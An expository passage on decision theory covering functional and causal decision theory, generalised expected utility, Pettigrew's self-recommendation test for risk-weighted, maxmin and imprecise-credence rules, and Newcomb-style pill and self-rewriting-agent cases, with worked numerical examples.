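Kosoy acknowledges that this theory has limits. Adding the same constant to every loss can change its recommendation, which never happens with expected utility. Its general agreement with functional theory also requires the problem to repeat enough times and to meet a further condition. It is sufficient that outcomes do not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability 0. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor violates this condition. An agent who would two-box on seeing a full box never sees one, but the box is empty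 because of what she would do if it were full. The condition holds again if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake.

### Where functional counterfactuals come from

Kosoy's model assumes a distribution for each policy, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume a graph that shows what depends on the agent's decision function. Neither explains how an agent could work out the distributions or the graph. Pearl explained how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say no comparable explanation exists for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

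The output of a function on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the agent's function returns "one-box", supposing that it returns "two-box" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Ordinary probability theory has no way to condition on a logical falsehood, and it is unclear which other facts should change when we suppose one.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the agent could imagine using a *different* function, which would involve no contradiction. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she would have to imagine that this model behaved like the new function, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

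They regard the problem as technical, because mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people often reason well about others who are predicting them. The comparison with mathematicians is only partly convincing. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false usually does not know whether it is true, but an agent who follows functional decision theory must be able to suppose that she two-boxes even after working out that she will one-box.

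The missing account affects what the theory recommends. Suppose the predictor is still right 99 per cent of the time but relies on a physical trait that correlates with one-boxing, without modelling how anyone reasons. On Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction, this correlation is merely statistical. Changing the output of the agent's function would not change the prediction, so two-boxing is better by 1,000. The recommendation is reversed even though the accuracy and the prizes are the same. Real predictors may combine models of the agent's reasoning with statistical cues. Applying functional theory to such cases would require a way to determine how far the prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

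### Combining the two kinds of unification

The formula in this section and GEU generalise different parts of expected utility. GEU varies how beliefs and utilities combine, through the operations ⊗ and ⊕ and the order on values. The formula with "if" keeps ordinary multiplication and addition and varies how the agent's beliefs depend on the act. A natural way to combine them is to give each act its own plausibility measure Plₐ:

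GEU(a) = [Plₐ(a yields x₁) ⊗ x₁] ⊕ … ⊕ [Plₐ(a yields xₖ) ⊗ xₖ]

Conditions E1 to E4 concern only the operations and the order, so they can stay as they are. Chu and Halpern's results about which rules have a GEU representation assume a single measure for all acts, so they would have to be restated and proved again.

Newcomb's problem shows how the two choices interact. Under Buchak's rule with R(p) = p², the evidential or functional supposition gives one-boxing a value of 0.99² × 1,000,000 = 980,100 and two-boxing a value of 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 1,100. Under the causal supposition, two-boxing is better by exactly 1,000 for any risk function.

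| | Causal supposition | Evidential or functional supposition |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Two-boxing | One-boxing |
| Risk-weighted, R(p) = p² | Two-boxing | One-boxing |
| Maximin | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |

Maximin recommends two-boxing under every supposition because the worst outcome is 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing. If the predictor were perfect, the evidential and functional suppositions would rule out the cases where she is wrong, so the worst outcomes would be 1,000,000 and 1,000, and maximin would recommend one-boxing. Extreme risk aversion can also lead evidential and functional agents to two-box. If R(p) = pᵏ and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they switch to two-boxing once k exceeds about 687.

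GEU can sometimes reproduce these differences with a single measure if we redescribe the states. Instead of "full" and "empty", we can use "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong":

| | Right (0.99) | Wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Ordinary expected utility now gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. If the states are instead "full" and "empty", with a single credence for each, it favours two-boxing by 1,000. Both tables describe the same boxes and the same predictor, so choosing which states get a single probability takes a side between causal theory and its rivals. A partition-invariant formula, which gives the same values however we divide up the states, avoids this by stating explicitly how the states depend on the act. An agent who is unsure which kind of dependence matters could give weight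 to both causal and evidential values.

Kosoy's disambiguative theory already varies both parts. It replaces a single distribution with a set, as maxmin expected utility does, and allows outcomes to depend on the agent's policy. A general framework would need to vary both parts for the other rules that GEU covers. It would also need to specify whether an agent updates on what she sees before she compares her options, as the transparent boxes show.

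## Does a decision theory recommend itself?

None of these general frameworks determines which decision rule an agent should use, and comparing rules by their results already requires a decision rule. Pettigrew avoids this problem by having the agent judge each theory by its own standards. Suppose she uses a theory both to make everyday decisions and to choose which theory to use. The theory is *self-recommending* if it permits itself in that choice and *self-undermining* if it forbids itself. In an October 2025 paper in *Theory and Decision*, Pettigrew and colleagues claim that no self-undermining theory can be correct. But a self-recommending theory need not be correct, because a theory that permits every act also permits itself.

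The test is informative only when the agent is unsure which decision she will face. If she knows, each rule ranks itself first, as in the choice between medicines.

### Why a sure loss is not enough

Philosophers have long judged decision theories by looking for a series of choices in which following the theory guarantees a loss. In *Lecture 4*, Pettigrew (2025) gives an example about a tennis match. One bookie charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if Paolini wins, and another charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if she loses. An agent who accepts both gains £1 whoever wins. An agent who uses maximin declines both, because each bet taken alone could lose £1. A risk-weighted agent with credence 0.5 in each result and the risk function R(p) = p³ also declines both, because she values each bet at −1 + 0.125 × 3 = −0.625.

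Pettigrew objects to this style of argument because a theory might do badly in one series of choices and make up for it in others. Suppose there is an even chance that the second bookie will instead offer the first bet again. By the risk-weighted agent's standards, declining everything has a value of 0. The best alternative, accepting the first bet and then accepting the second only if it is on Paolini losing, has a value of −0.14. She therefore endorses her own choices, even though they sometimes cost her a sure £1. To judge her theory fairly, we have to weigh its results across all the situations she might face.

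### Picking strategies as options

A *picking strategy* is a plan that names one act for every decision problem the agent might face. She might write such a plan as instructions for a stockbroker, or choose a proxy whose habits she knows. Pettigrew and colleagues treat the choice among these plans as a decision problem of its own:

- The options are the picking strategies.
- Each state is a pair (ω, D), where ω is a state of the world and D is the decision problem the agent will face.
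- The utility of strategy s in the state (ω, D) is the utility in ω of the act that s picks from D.

The agent has a probability function p over the states of the world and a distribution µ over the decision problems. In the simplest case, the state and the decision problem are independent, so her credence in a pair (ω, D) is p(ω) × µ(D).

A strategy *picks for* a theory if it never picks an act that the theory forbids. In his lecture, Pettigrew calls a theory *strongly* self-undermining if it forbids every strategy that picks for it, and *weakly* self-undermining if it forbids some of them. An agent with a strongly self-undermining theory would not want anyone who follows that theory to choose for her.

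The idea of putting probabilities on future decision problems comes from Mark Schervish (1989) and Ben Levinstein (2017). They assumed that agents maximise expected utility and used these probabilities to score an agent's credences by how well those credences guide her choices. Pettigrew's test holds the credences fixed and scores the decision theory instead.

### Expected utility theory permits only its own picks

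The expected utility of a strategy is a sum over all pairs of states and problems. We can group this sum by problem:

EU(s) = µ(D₁) × EU(the act s picks from D₁) + µ(D₂) × EU(the act s picks from D₂) + …

Each term depends only on what the strategy picks from one problem, so the total is highest when every pick has the highest expected utility available in its problem. A strategy that picks for expected utility theory therefore has at least as high an expected utility as any other (Proposition 2.3 in the paper by Pettigrew and colleagues).

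By Proposition 2.5, no other strategies do as well, except those that differ only on problems with total probability 0. Suppose the patient has an even chance of facing the choice between the two medicines, whose expected utilities are 5.4 and 6. Planning to take medicine 1 then lowers the value of the plan by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the plan's choices in other problems cannot make up for the loss.

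These two results assume that the agent learns nothing about the world from finding out which problem she faces. Proposition 2.7 drops this assumption, and the best strategies are then those that almost surely pick an act with the highest expected utility *after* she updates on facing the problem. For instance, the patient might believe that her doctor would offer this choice with probability 0.8 if she had illness 1 and 0.2 if she had illness 2. Receiving the offer would raise her credence in illness 1 from 0.4 to 0.73, so her best plan would be to pick medicine 1.

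All three results assume that acts and states are independent and that adopting a strategy doesn't change which problems the agent faces. In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew left open whether causal and evidential decision theory pass the test when acts and states aren't independent.

### The Allais choices as a choice between plans

Theories designed to permit the Allais preferences do not fare as well. Suppose an agent may have to choose between two investments. Safe pays £1 million whatever happens. Risky pays £5 million if a certain firm survives and nothing if it fails. She thinks the odds of failure are 1 to 10, so her credence in it is 1/11. There is an 11 per cent chance that she will face this choice, and otherwise she simply receives £1 million. Her two possible plans have these results:

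| | Gets the choice, firm fails (0.01) | Gets the choice, firm survives (0.10) | Does not get the choice (0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to pick Safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Plan to pick Risky | £0 | £5m | £1m |

These are the probabilities and prizes of the first Allais choice, so an agent with the Allais preferences prefers the plan to pick Safe. But she may well prefer Risky once she faces the choice. Suppose R(p) = p² and the utilities of £0, £1 million and £5 million are 0, 1 and 2. When she faces the choice, Risky is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and Safe is worth 1. As plans, Risky is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.99 and Safe is worth 1. Her theory therefore requires her to pick Risky when she faces the choice, even though it forbids the strategy of picking it.

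A theory that ranks Safe above Risky in the direct choice also conflicts with its own ranking of plans if the agent receives nothing when she does not get the choice. The two plans then match the second Allais choice, and an agent with the Allais preferences prefers the plan to pick Risky. If she is exactly indifferent between Safe and Risky in the direct choice, we can add £1 to both outcomes of Risky. She then strictly prefers Risky in the direct choice, but £1 is presumably too little to change her preference in the first Allais choice, so her direct choice again conflicts with the plan she prefers.

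The same construction works for any breach of the *independence axiom*. Suppose an agent prefers act a to act b. The axiom requires her to prefer a lottery that gives her a with probability α and otherwise c to the same lottery with b in place of a. If her theory reverses this preference, we can let her choose between a and b with probability α and otherwise leave c as her only act. The plan to pick a is then the first lottery, and the plan to pick b is the second. She prefers the plan to pick b, but picks a when she faces the choice.

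Defenders of a risk-sensitive theory could apply it only to ordinary acts and not to strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues object that its proponents present it as a theory for every kind of decision. Its recommendations depend only on the probabilities and utilities of outcomes, and an ordinary choice between lottery tickets could have the same probabilities and prizes as those in the table. A defender would have to explain why the theory applies to the tickets but not to the strategies.

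Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, propose a different restriction on scope. They argue that risk-weighted theory applies only to "grand world" decision problems, Savage's term for problems whose outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. If they are right, the direct choice between two sums of money is too small a problem for the theory, and a defender could disregard its advice to pick Risky there. That would weaken the charge that the theory undermines itself, but it would also seriously weaken the case for the theory. Thoma and Weisberg argue that the theory struggles to produce the usual Allais preferences in the grand world, and accommodating those preferences is a large part of its appeal.

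A defender could instead change how the agent updates her credences. To pick Safe, as her preferred plan requires, she would have to lower her credence that the firm survives from 0.91 to below 0.71 on learning that she has the choice. *Conditionalisation*, the standard Bayesian method of updating, leaves her credence unchanged, because getting the choice is no evidence about the firm. The defender can reply that several standard arguments for conditionalisation assume that agents maximise expected utility. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that changing the method is a possible way out but call it "a significant bullet to bite".

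The numbers in the example make this hard to accept. If the agent had stood to receive nothing instead of £1 million when she did not get the choice, she would have preferred the plan to pick Risky, even with the same credence. Her confidence in the firm would therefore depend on a prize she did not receive.

### How often risk-weighted theory fails

The Allais example depends on carefully chosen probabilities. A defender of risk-weighted theory may admit that her theory would undermine itself under that uncertainty, but reply that she is not uncertain in that way. Dutch book arguments show that a bookie could guarantee a profit from anyone whose credences break the laws of probability, and people similarly reply that few of us expect to meet such a bookie. The usual answer is that the possible loss reveals an inconsistency in the agent's attitudes, whether or not she ever meets a bookie.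 One could answer the defender in the same way.

Pettigrew and colleagues also tried to show that the failure is common. No theory fails under every kind of uncertainty, since an agent who is certain which problem is coming always approves of her own pick. They therefore searched numerically through more natural cases:

- The agent will face a choice between two acts, and there are two possible states. Her credence in one of the states is 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
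- Her risk function is R(p) = pᵏ, with k from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, leaving out k = 1.
- The four utilities in the problem are independent draws from a beta distribution. This is a family of distributions over an interval that includes the uniform distribution and many with a single peak. Both of its parameters run from 1 to 5.

In each of these 3,375 combinations, the agent strictly prefers some other strategy to any that follows her own theory, and she can always find such a strategy among those that use a slightly different k. The search shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived pairs of decisions, but it covers only power functions and choices between two acts, and Pettigrew and colleagues have no general theorem.

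In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew finds which risk functions an agent would prefer to her own. Given a credence of 0.3 and a uniform distribution over the utilities, an agent with k = 2 prefers any k from about 1.2 up to 2. She would like to be less averse to risk, but she doesn't prefer expected utility theory, where k = 1. A risk-seeking agent with k = 0.5 prefers any k from 0.5 up to about 1.1, which includes expected utility theory. An agent who switches to a value she prefers may then want to switch again. For example, one who moves from k = 2 to k = 1.5 then prefers values between 1.05 and 1.5.

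The preferred change can also be away from risk neutrality. In his lecture, Pettigrew considers an agent who will be able to buy a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins. She doesn't yet know the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £10. If her credence in a win is 0.5 and she maximises expected utility, she buys at any price up to £5, and this is also her best plan beforehand. With R(p) = p², she would buy at any price up to £2.50, but beforehand this plan has a risk-weighted value of about −£0.17, so she would rather have a proxy who refuses at every price.

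The difference arises because the plan wins only if the price is low *and* Paolini wins. The chance of both is 0.125, and squaring it gives the winnings very little weight. The 2023 draft reports a preference in the same direction. An agent with k = 2 and a credence of 0.3 who will be offered a bet at an unknown price prefers k = 2.1 to her own value under several beta distributions.

### Maxmin expected utility and Ellsberg's urn

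Maxmin expected utility can also be strongly self-undermining. Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, provides the example. Pettigrew and colleagues add a £1 bonus to the two bets that people usually reject:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Bet 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Bet 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Bet 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

The agent will choose either between 1E and 1F or between 2E and 2F. Suppose her utility is linear in pounds and her credal set allows any probability of black from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected utilities are 3.33 for 1E and 1 for 1F, and 4.33 for 2E and 6.67 for 2F. Maxmin expected utility therefore recommends 1E in the first problem and 2F in the second.

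Now suppose she thinks each problem is equally likely. The value of a strategy for each colour of ball is the average of what its two bets pay:

| Strategy | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1E and 2F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1F and 2E | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1E and 2E | 10.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.83 |
| 1F and 2F | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 3.83 |

Maxmin expected utility requires the agent to pick 1E and 2F, but as a strategy this is worth exactly 1 less than picking 1F and 2E, whatever the colour of the ball. If the ball is black, bet 1F pays more and bet 2E pays less. These effects cancel when averaged over the two problems, so picking 1F and 2E is free of the uncertainty that the agent wants to avoid. When she faces only one of the problems, the effects no longer cancel, so she avoids 1F in the first problem and 2E in the second.

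The result also depends on how likely she thinks each problem is. If her probability of facing the first problem is below 0.35 or above 0.65, the strategy of picking 1E and 2F has the highest minimum expected utility, and the theory endorses itself. Pettigrew and colleagues prove a more general result for an agent who has a precise distribution over the problems, provided that ties for the highest expected utility have probability 0. This condition holds, for example, when she will be offered a bet at an unknown price and no single price has positive probability. Maxmin expected utility then permits a strategy only if its picks almost surely maximise expected utility under some probability function in the credal set. The theory therefore forbids its own picks whenever no single function in the set meets this condition for them.

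An agent with imprecise beliefs about the urn might also have imprecise beliefs about which problem she will face, in which case the theorem would not apply to her. Pettigrew and colleagues still find it troubling that she would have to abandon her theory if she acquired enough evidence to make those beliefs precise.

### Rules that leave several acts open

Many supporters of imprecise credences prefer rules more permissive than maxmin expected utility. The two most prominent are maximality, which excludes an act only if the same alternative has higher expected utility on every probability function in the credal set, and E-admissibility, which permits an act if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of those functions.

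E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two acts, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the patient's probability p of illness 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and she could also take a treatment worth 5 under either illness. Medicine 1 is worth 3 + 6p and medicine 2 is worth 10 − 10p. For every p in the range, at least one medicine is worth 5.625 or more, so E-admissibility excludes the new treatment. But medicine 1 is worth only 4.2 when p is 0.2, and medicine 2 is worth only 4 when p is 0.6. Neither medicine is better than the treatment across the whole range, so maximality permits the treatment.

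Neither rule is strongly self-undermining under the natural ways of extending the credal set to cover the unknown decision problem. The agent can select one probability function from her credal set and, in every decision problem, pick an act that maximises expected utility relative to that function. Both rules permit each of these acts. By Proposition 2.3, the whole strategy also has at least as much expected utility as any other relative to that function, so both rules permit it too.

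But E-admissibility forbids many other strategies that follow its advice. In the Ellsberg case it permits both bets in each problem, so all four strategies follow its advice. A probability function favours 1E over 1F only if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and 2F over 2E only if it is at least 13/30. No function meets both conditions, so E-admissibility forbids the strategy of picking 1E and 2F. This assumes that the agent gives both problems some chance of arising and that the problems are independent of the colour of the ball.

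The agent must therefore coordinate her picks across problems, even though she will face only one of them. Pettigrew and colleagues illustrate this with two problems. In one, she chooses between £10 for certain and a bet that pays £20 if a proposition X is false. In the other, the bet pays £20 if X is true. Suppose the problems are equally likely and her credal set contains just two functions, which give X probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Planning to take the £10 in both problems has an expected value of 10 on either function. But on each function, she can get an expected value of 11 by planning to take the bet with the higher expected value on that function and the £10 in the other problem. E-admissibility therefore forbids the plan that guarantees her £10, although it permits her to take the £10 in either problem considered alone.

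Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that one might doubt whether this coordination has any value. Maximality does not require the coordination in this example, because the alternative worth 11 on one function is worth only 9 on the other.

Both rules can forbid the agent to randomise among the acts they permit. In the Ellsberg case with equally likely problems, suppose she tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets in whichever problem she faces. Her average payoff is then £5.50 for every colour of ball, compared with £6 from the strategy of picking 1F and 2E, so that strategy has a higher expected payoff under every probability function. The same calculation applies if she doesn't toss a coin but thinks she is equally likely to pick either bet.

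Randomising can be acceptable when there is only one problem. The two medicines have equal expected utility when the probability of illness 1 is 0.4375, which lies in the patient's range of 0.2 to 0.6. At that probability, tossing a coin to choose between the medicines has the same expected utility as choosing either one. In the Ellsberg problems the break-even probabilities differ, so no single probability function gives the options equal expected utility in both.

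Maximality permits more strategies than E-admissibility because it rules out a strategy only if some single alternative has higher expected utility on every probability function in the credal set. Proposition 4.10 shows that this extra freedom disappears under the precise distributions without ties that also caused trouble for maxmin expected utility. Maximality then permits only strategies that almost surely maximise expected utility for a single probability function. The proof uses a version of Wald's complete class theorem. If a strategy is not the best on any probability function, some other strategy does better in every state of the world and therefore has higher expected utility on every function in the credal set.

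In a 2023 draft, Pettigrew counted E-admissibility and maximality as self-undermining. He treated an agent's pick among the acts these rules leave open as a matter of chance, and he found many credal sets in which every probability function assigns higher expected utility to using a different rule, the one that maximises expected utility at the midpoint of the set. The 2025 paper is more lenient because it also considers agents who settle their picks in advance.

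Supporters of imprecise credences could also represent the agent's uncertainty about her own picks by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Maximality can then avoid recommending against itself, because different precise strategies would be better according to different probability functions. E-admissibility still recommends against itself when it is extended to such cases in what Pettigrew and colleagues consider the natural way. It is also hard to see how anyone could deliberately carry out an imprecise strategy, except perhaps by tossing a coin of unknown bias.

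Another option is to change how we score a rule that leaves several acts open. If we gave it the utility of the best of those acts, a rule that never excludes anything would score highest. The agent could instead consult an expert or look for more evidence in such cases, but Pettigrew and colleagues ask why her acts didn't already include these possibilities.

The simplest response is to accept the demand for coordination and have the agent select one probability function from her credal set and use it throughout. In his lecture, Pettigrew says that this amounts to *permissivism* about precise credences, the view that the same evidence can make several precise credences reasonable. Pettigrew and colleagues see one remaining difference, which is that an agent with a credal set can still regard two acts as incomparable, even though she must choose as if she had a single probability function.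 It is unclear what practical difference this would make, since she would act like an expected utility maximiser.

### Rules for agents without probabilities

Rules for choosing under total ignorance passed the test in the 2023 draft. Pettigrew considers an agent who might face any choice between two acts whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Both acts might yield 0 in the state that obtains, so every decision theory has a worst case of 0. Maximin compares worst cases, so it ranks all the theories equally and permits itself. Similar reasoning applies to maximax, which ranks acts by their best outcomes, and to the Hurwicz criterion.

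Maximin still recommends itself when fewer problems are possible. The worst outcome of a strategy is the lowest of its worst outcomes in the separate problems, and maximin makes each of these as high as it can be. The Hurwicz criterion may not recommend itself. Suppose an agent who gives equal weight to the best and worst outcomes may have to choose between a sure 4 and an act that yields 0 or 10. She values the uncertain act at 5, so she picks it. Now suppose she might instead face a problem with only one act, which yields 4 or 20. The best outcome of either plan is then 20. The worst is 0 if she plans to pick the uncertain act and 4 if she plans to take the sure 4, so the plans are worth 10 and 12. By the same criterion, she should therefore plan to take the sure 4, even though she would pick the uncertain act when considering that problem alone.

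The fact that maximin recommends itself is little reason to adopt it. In its simplest form, the rule permits an act worth 0 in one state and 0.5 in another, even when an alternative is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Pettigrew shows that we can add a ban on such acts without making the rule self-undermining. But maximin still leads an agent to decline both bets on the tennis match when accepting both would guarantee a profit. It recommends itself partly because it considers only the worst outcome of each strategy.

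### Can a correct theory forbid its own use?

Pettigrew and colleagues offer a proof by contradiction that no self-undermining theory is correct. Suppose that a self-undermining theory is correct. Then the options it forbids are impermissible, and one of them is the strategy of picking as the theory requires. But following the correct theory of rational choice surely cannot be impermissible, so the theory is not correct.

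It might be reasonable to avoid a correct theory that was too difficult to apply or took too many resources. The argument excludes such cases by assuming that the agent can follow the theory perfectly and without using any resources.

However, the argument doesn't justify its step from acts to plans. Someone who accepts a risk-sensitive theory can hold that choosing Risky is right when she faces the choice, but that a plan to choose it is wrong beforehand. The act and the plan are options in different decision problems with different probabilities, so no option is both permissible and impermissible. A contradiction requires the further principle that a plan is permissible if each act in it is permissible in its own problem. In the Allais case, this principle has much the same effect as the independence axiom, which she already rejects. The argument also depends on her uncertainty about future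 decisions. If that uncertainty causes no conflict, her theory doesn't forbid its own use.

Pettigrew and colleagues also give a more practical argument, which is harder to dismiss. The agent gets conflicting advice, since her theory recommends that she pick Risky but instruct her stockbroker to pick Safe. They compare this to an example David Lewis gave in 1971 when discussing inductive methods. If the magazine *Consumer Bulletin* rated its rival *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself not acceptable, readers could no longer trust it completely.

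Conflicts between a plan and a later choice are sometimes reasonable. Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens to distort his judgement. A causal decision theorist may pay in advance to become a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, because doing so changes what she will find in the boxes. But in the investment example, the agent's tastes and her confidence in the firm stay the same, and her plan has no effect on what she is offered. Her attitude changes only because she has learned that she did not receive the £1 million outright.

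Buchak defended risk-weighted agents against related criticisms before the self-recommendation argument appeared. An earlier argument by Pettigrew treated an agent's value for each act as an estimate of the utility it will yield. Suppose a bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 or nothing. An agent with R(p) = p² values each bet at 25, and an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors for the two bets add up to 6,250 for the risk-weighted agent and 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* replies that this shows the agent's estimates are worse, but not that the agent chooses a worse act. That reply doesn't work against the self-recommendation argument, which evaluates the agent's choices. Her *Replies to Commentators* also responds to criticisms of how her theory handles the Allais preferences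 and Dutch books.

Buchak's defence of risk-weighted agents who make several choices over time bears more directly on the conflict. She maintains that either of two approaches can show that such agents are rational. In *resolute choice*, an agent adopts the plan she considers best and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when considering the later decision by itself. In *sophisticated choice*, she predicts what she will later prefer and chooses only among plans she would actually carry out. Rachael Briggs disputes that sophisticated choice succeeds.

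In the investment example, a resolute agent who planned to pick Safe would do so when the time came. But her choice would no longer depend only on her credences, utilities and attitude to risk. Two agents alike in these respects could face the same choice and rationally pick differently because only one of them had made a plan beforehand.

A sophisticated agent would expect to pick Risky, so she would not count the plan to pick Safe among her options. This explains why she need not regret failing to follow that plan, but only if she has to make the later choice herself. If a stockbroker will follow her instructions exactly, both plans are available, and she will tell the broker to pick Safe.

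## When adopting a procedure changes the choices an agent meets

The results about self-recommendation assume that an agent's choice of rule has no effect on which decision problems she meets. This assumption fails when other people can tell which rule she uses and treat her accordingly. For example, thieves may leave a shopkeeper alone if he always chases them, even when the goods are worth less than the risk. To allow for such effects, we can let the probability of each problem depend on the rule. If µ(D | r) is the probability of facing problem D if the agent adopts rule r, the value of adopting r is

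V(r) = µ(D₁ | r) × EU(the act r picks from D₁) + µ(D₂ | r) × EU(the act r picks from D₂) + …

In Pettigrew's version the weights were the same for every rule, so picking the best act in each problem gave the highest total. Once the weights vary with the rule r, a rule that picks worse acts can have a higher total because it leads the agent to better problems.

### A pill that makes its taker a one-boxer

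Newcomb's problem fits this formula if we treat "opaque box full" and "opaque box empty" as two separate problems. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each, but the chance of a full box is 0.99 for a one-boxer and 0.01 for a two-boxer. V(r) is therefore 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as in evidential decision theory.

Suppose a causal decision theorist knows that a predictor will examine her next week, and someone offers her a pill that will make her one-box. Causal theory counts the pill's effect on what the predictor will find. If she would otherwise certainly two-box, the pill is worth 979,000 to her, because the better chance of a full box is worth 980,000 and she will give up the 1,000 in the other box. The pill is worth less if she might have one-boxed anyway.

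If she gets the offer after the predictor has examined her, the pill cannot affect the contents of the box. It only makes her leave $1,000 behind, so she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it. If she doesn't know whether the examination has already happened, and q is her credence that it is still to come, the pill is worth $(980,000q − 1,000) to her. She should take it if q is above about 0.1 per cent.

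The predictor does not have to be very accurate. If the predictor is right with probability d, taking the pill in advance is worth (2d − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000, which is positive when d is above 50.05 per cent.

An evidential decision theorist gains nothing from the pill in the original problem, because she one-boxes without it. But when the boxes are transparent, she takes both if she sees the million, so a pill that stopped her from taking both would be worth 979,010 to her beforehand.

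### The successor to causal decision theory

The pill deals with only one problem. Soares and Fallenstein ask which general rule a causal agent would choose if it could rewrite its own code. They start with a program that will soon play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

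Before it is copied, the program can rewrite itself to cooperate. Both players will then cooperate, so the program will get 2 instead of 1, and causal theory recommends the change. After it is copied, the program can no longer affect what the copy does. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so causal theory recommends defecting. The program has the same preferences at both times, but its act has different effects.

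Soares and Fallenstein generalise from this case. At time t, causal theory recommends a successor rule that will always pick the acts that were best according to causal reasoning at t. An agent who adopts this rule on Monday will one-box if a predictor examines her on Tuesday but two-box if it examined her on Sunday, even though the prizes and the predictor's accuracy are the same. On Monday she has no reason to choose a rule that one-boxes in both cases, because one-boxing in the Sunday case would cost her $1,000 without changing what the predictor found.

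A prediction made after the adoption can still rest on earlier information, and then the successor does not respond to it. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a researcher who can release a virus that will cost him and a wealthy artificial agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million. He can predict the agent perfectly from its code, and he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, causal theory recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. A causal agent that expects the researcher to obtain its code will therefore commit beforehand to refusing, and he will not release the virus.

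In the *retro blackmail* variant, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, but he will decide by working out what the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself. The agent's action now has no causal influence on that. If the original code would commit to refusing, no virus will come whatever the agent does. If it would not, the virus will come, and an agent that has committed itself will lose $50 million more than one that pays. By causal reasoning, committing can therefore only do harm, so the agent does not commit. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Depending on how one draws the causal graph, the agent might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from making the commitment for it.

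Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal agents able to rewrite themselves would not end up with a satisfactory rule. A causal theorist can accept their account of what happens but reject this conclusion, because the agent never had an available act that would have left it richer, given what the original code would do.

### The right act and the procedure worth having

A causal theorist can take the pill and still believe that two-boxing is rational, because her theory is a *criterion* for the right act in a given problem. She can judge a procedure by all its effects, including its effects on people who notice it.

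Derek Parfit defended this separation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a case he took from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He no longer responds to threats, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

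Parfit applied the same reasoning to whole theories. A theory about what we have most reason to do may require us to acquire dispositions that lead to acts it rules out. If it requires us to believe a different theory, he calls it *self-effacing*. He argued that this does not show the theory is false, because a theory can be true even if believing it has bad effects. This defence does not help the risk-weighted investor who wanted her stockbroker to pick Safe, because her plan had no such side effects.

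David Gauthier drew a different conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a *straightforward maximiser*, who picks the best act in each choice, with a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly, but better than by guessing.

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, his model works as follows. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability a, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for a cooperator with probability b, in which case he exploits her. If half the population is constrained, the average payoffs are

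constrained: ½(1 + a) + ½(1 − b)

straightforward: ½(1 + 2b) + ½(1)

The constrained maximiser does better when a is more than three times b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, she averages 1.3 and the straightforward maximiser averages 1.2. If b rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximiser does better, averaging 1.3 to her 1.25.

Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Cooperating is then rational even when defecting would pay more. Parfit rejected this inference. The drug example is a strong counterexample to its most general form, since few people would call the man's behaviour rational merely because he had good reason to cause it. Gauthier's argument is more persuasive for a disposition such as keeping agreements, which the agent can endorse while she acts on it.

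### Judging acts and judging policies

The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which part of the sum in V(r) matters for rationality. A causal theorist holds that rationality concerns only the agent's choice in the problem she faces, so when the weights µ(D | r) favour one-boxers, agents are merely being rewarded for irrationality. Defenders of policy-based and functional theories hold that rationality concerns the whole sum, including the weights.

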